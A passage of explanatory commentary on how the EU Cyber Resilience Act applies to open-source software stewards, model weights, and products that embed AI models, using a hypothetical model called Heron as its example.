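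The Act regulates foundations more lightly. It defines an open-source software steward as an organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source programs intended for commercial use and ensures they remain viable. The Linux Foundation would probably count as one for PyTorch and vLLM. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators and encourage people to report flaws. It must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. Stewards can't be fined for breaking these rules. The article on stewards applies only from 11 December 2027.

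The Act probably doesn't cover weights on their own. It applies to products with digital elements and defines software as computer code, whereas a Safetensors file holds numbers and an index. A regulator might argue that weights function as code, but the steward rules apply only to software under a free and open-source licence, which would still exclude many large models. Qwen3.8-Max's licence wouldn't qualify because it sets a revenue limit for hosting businesses. Hugging Face wouldn't become responsible for the models just by hosting them.

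When a company builds a model into a product it sells in Europe, the Act covers the whole product, including the model. If a coding assistant ran on Heron, the assistant's manufacturer would have to deal with the missing password checks. From December 2027, it would also have to report the flaw to whoever maintains Heron and share any fix it had written. There may be no maintainer to receive the report, because the Act doesn't require Heron to have one.
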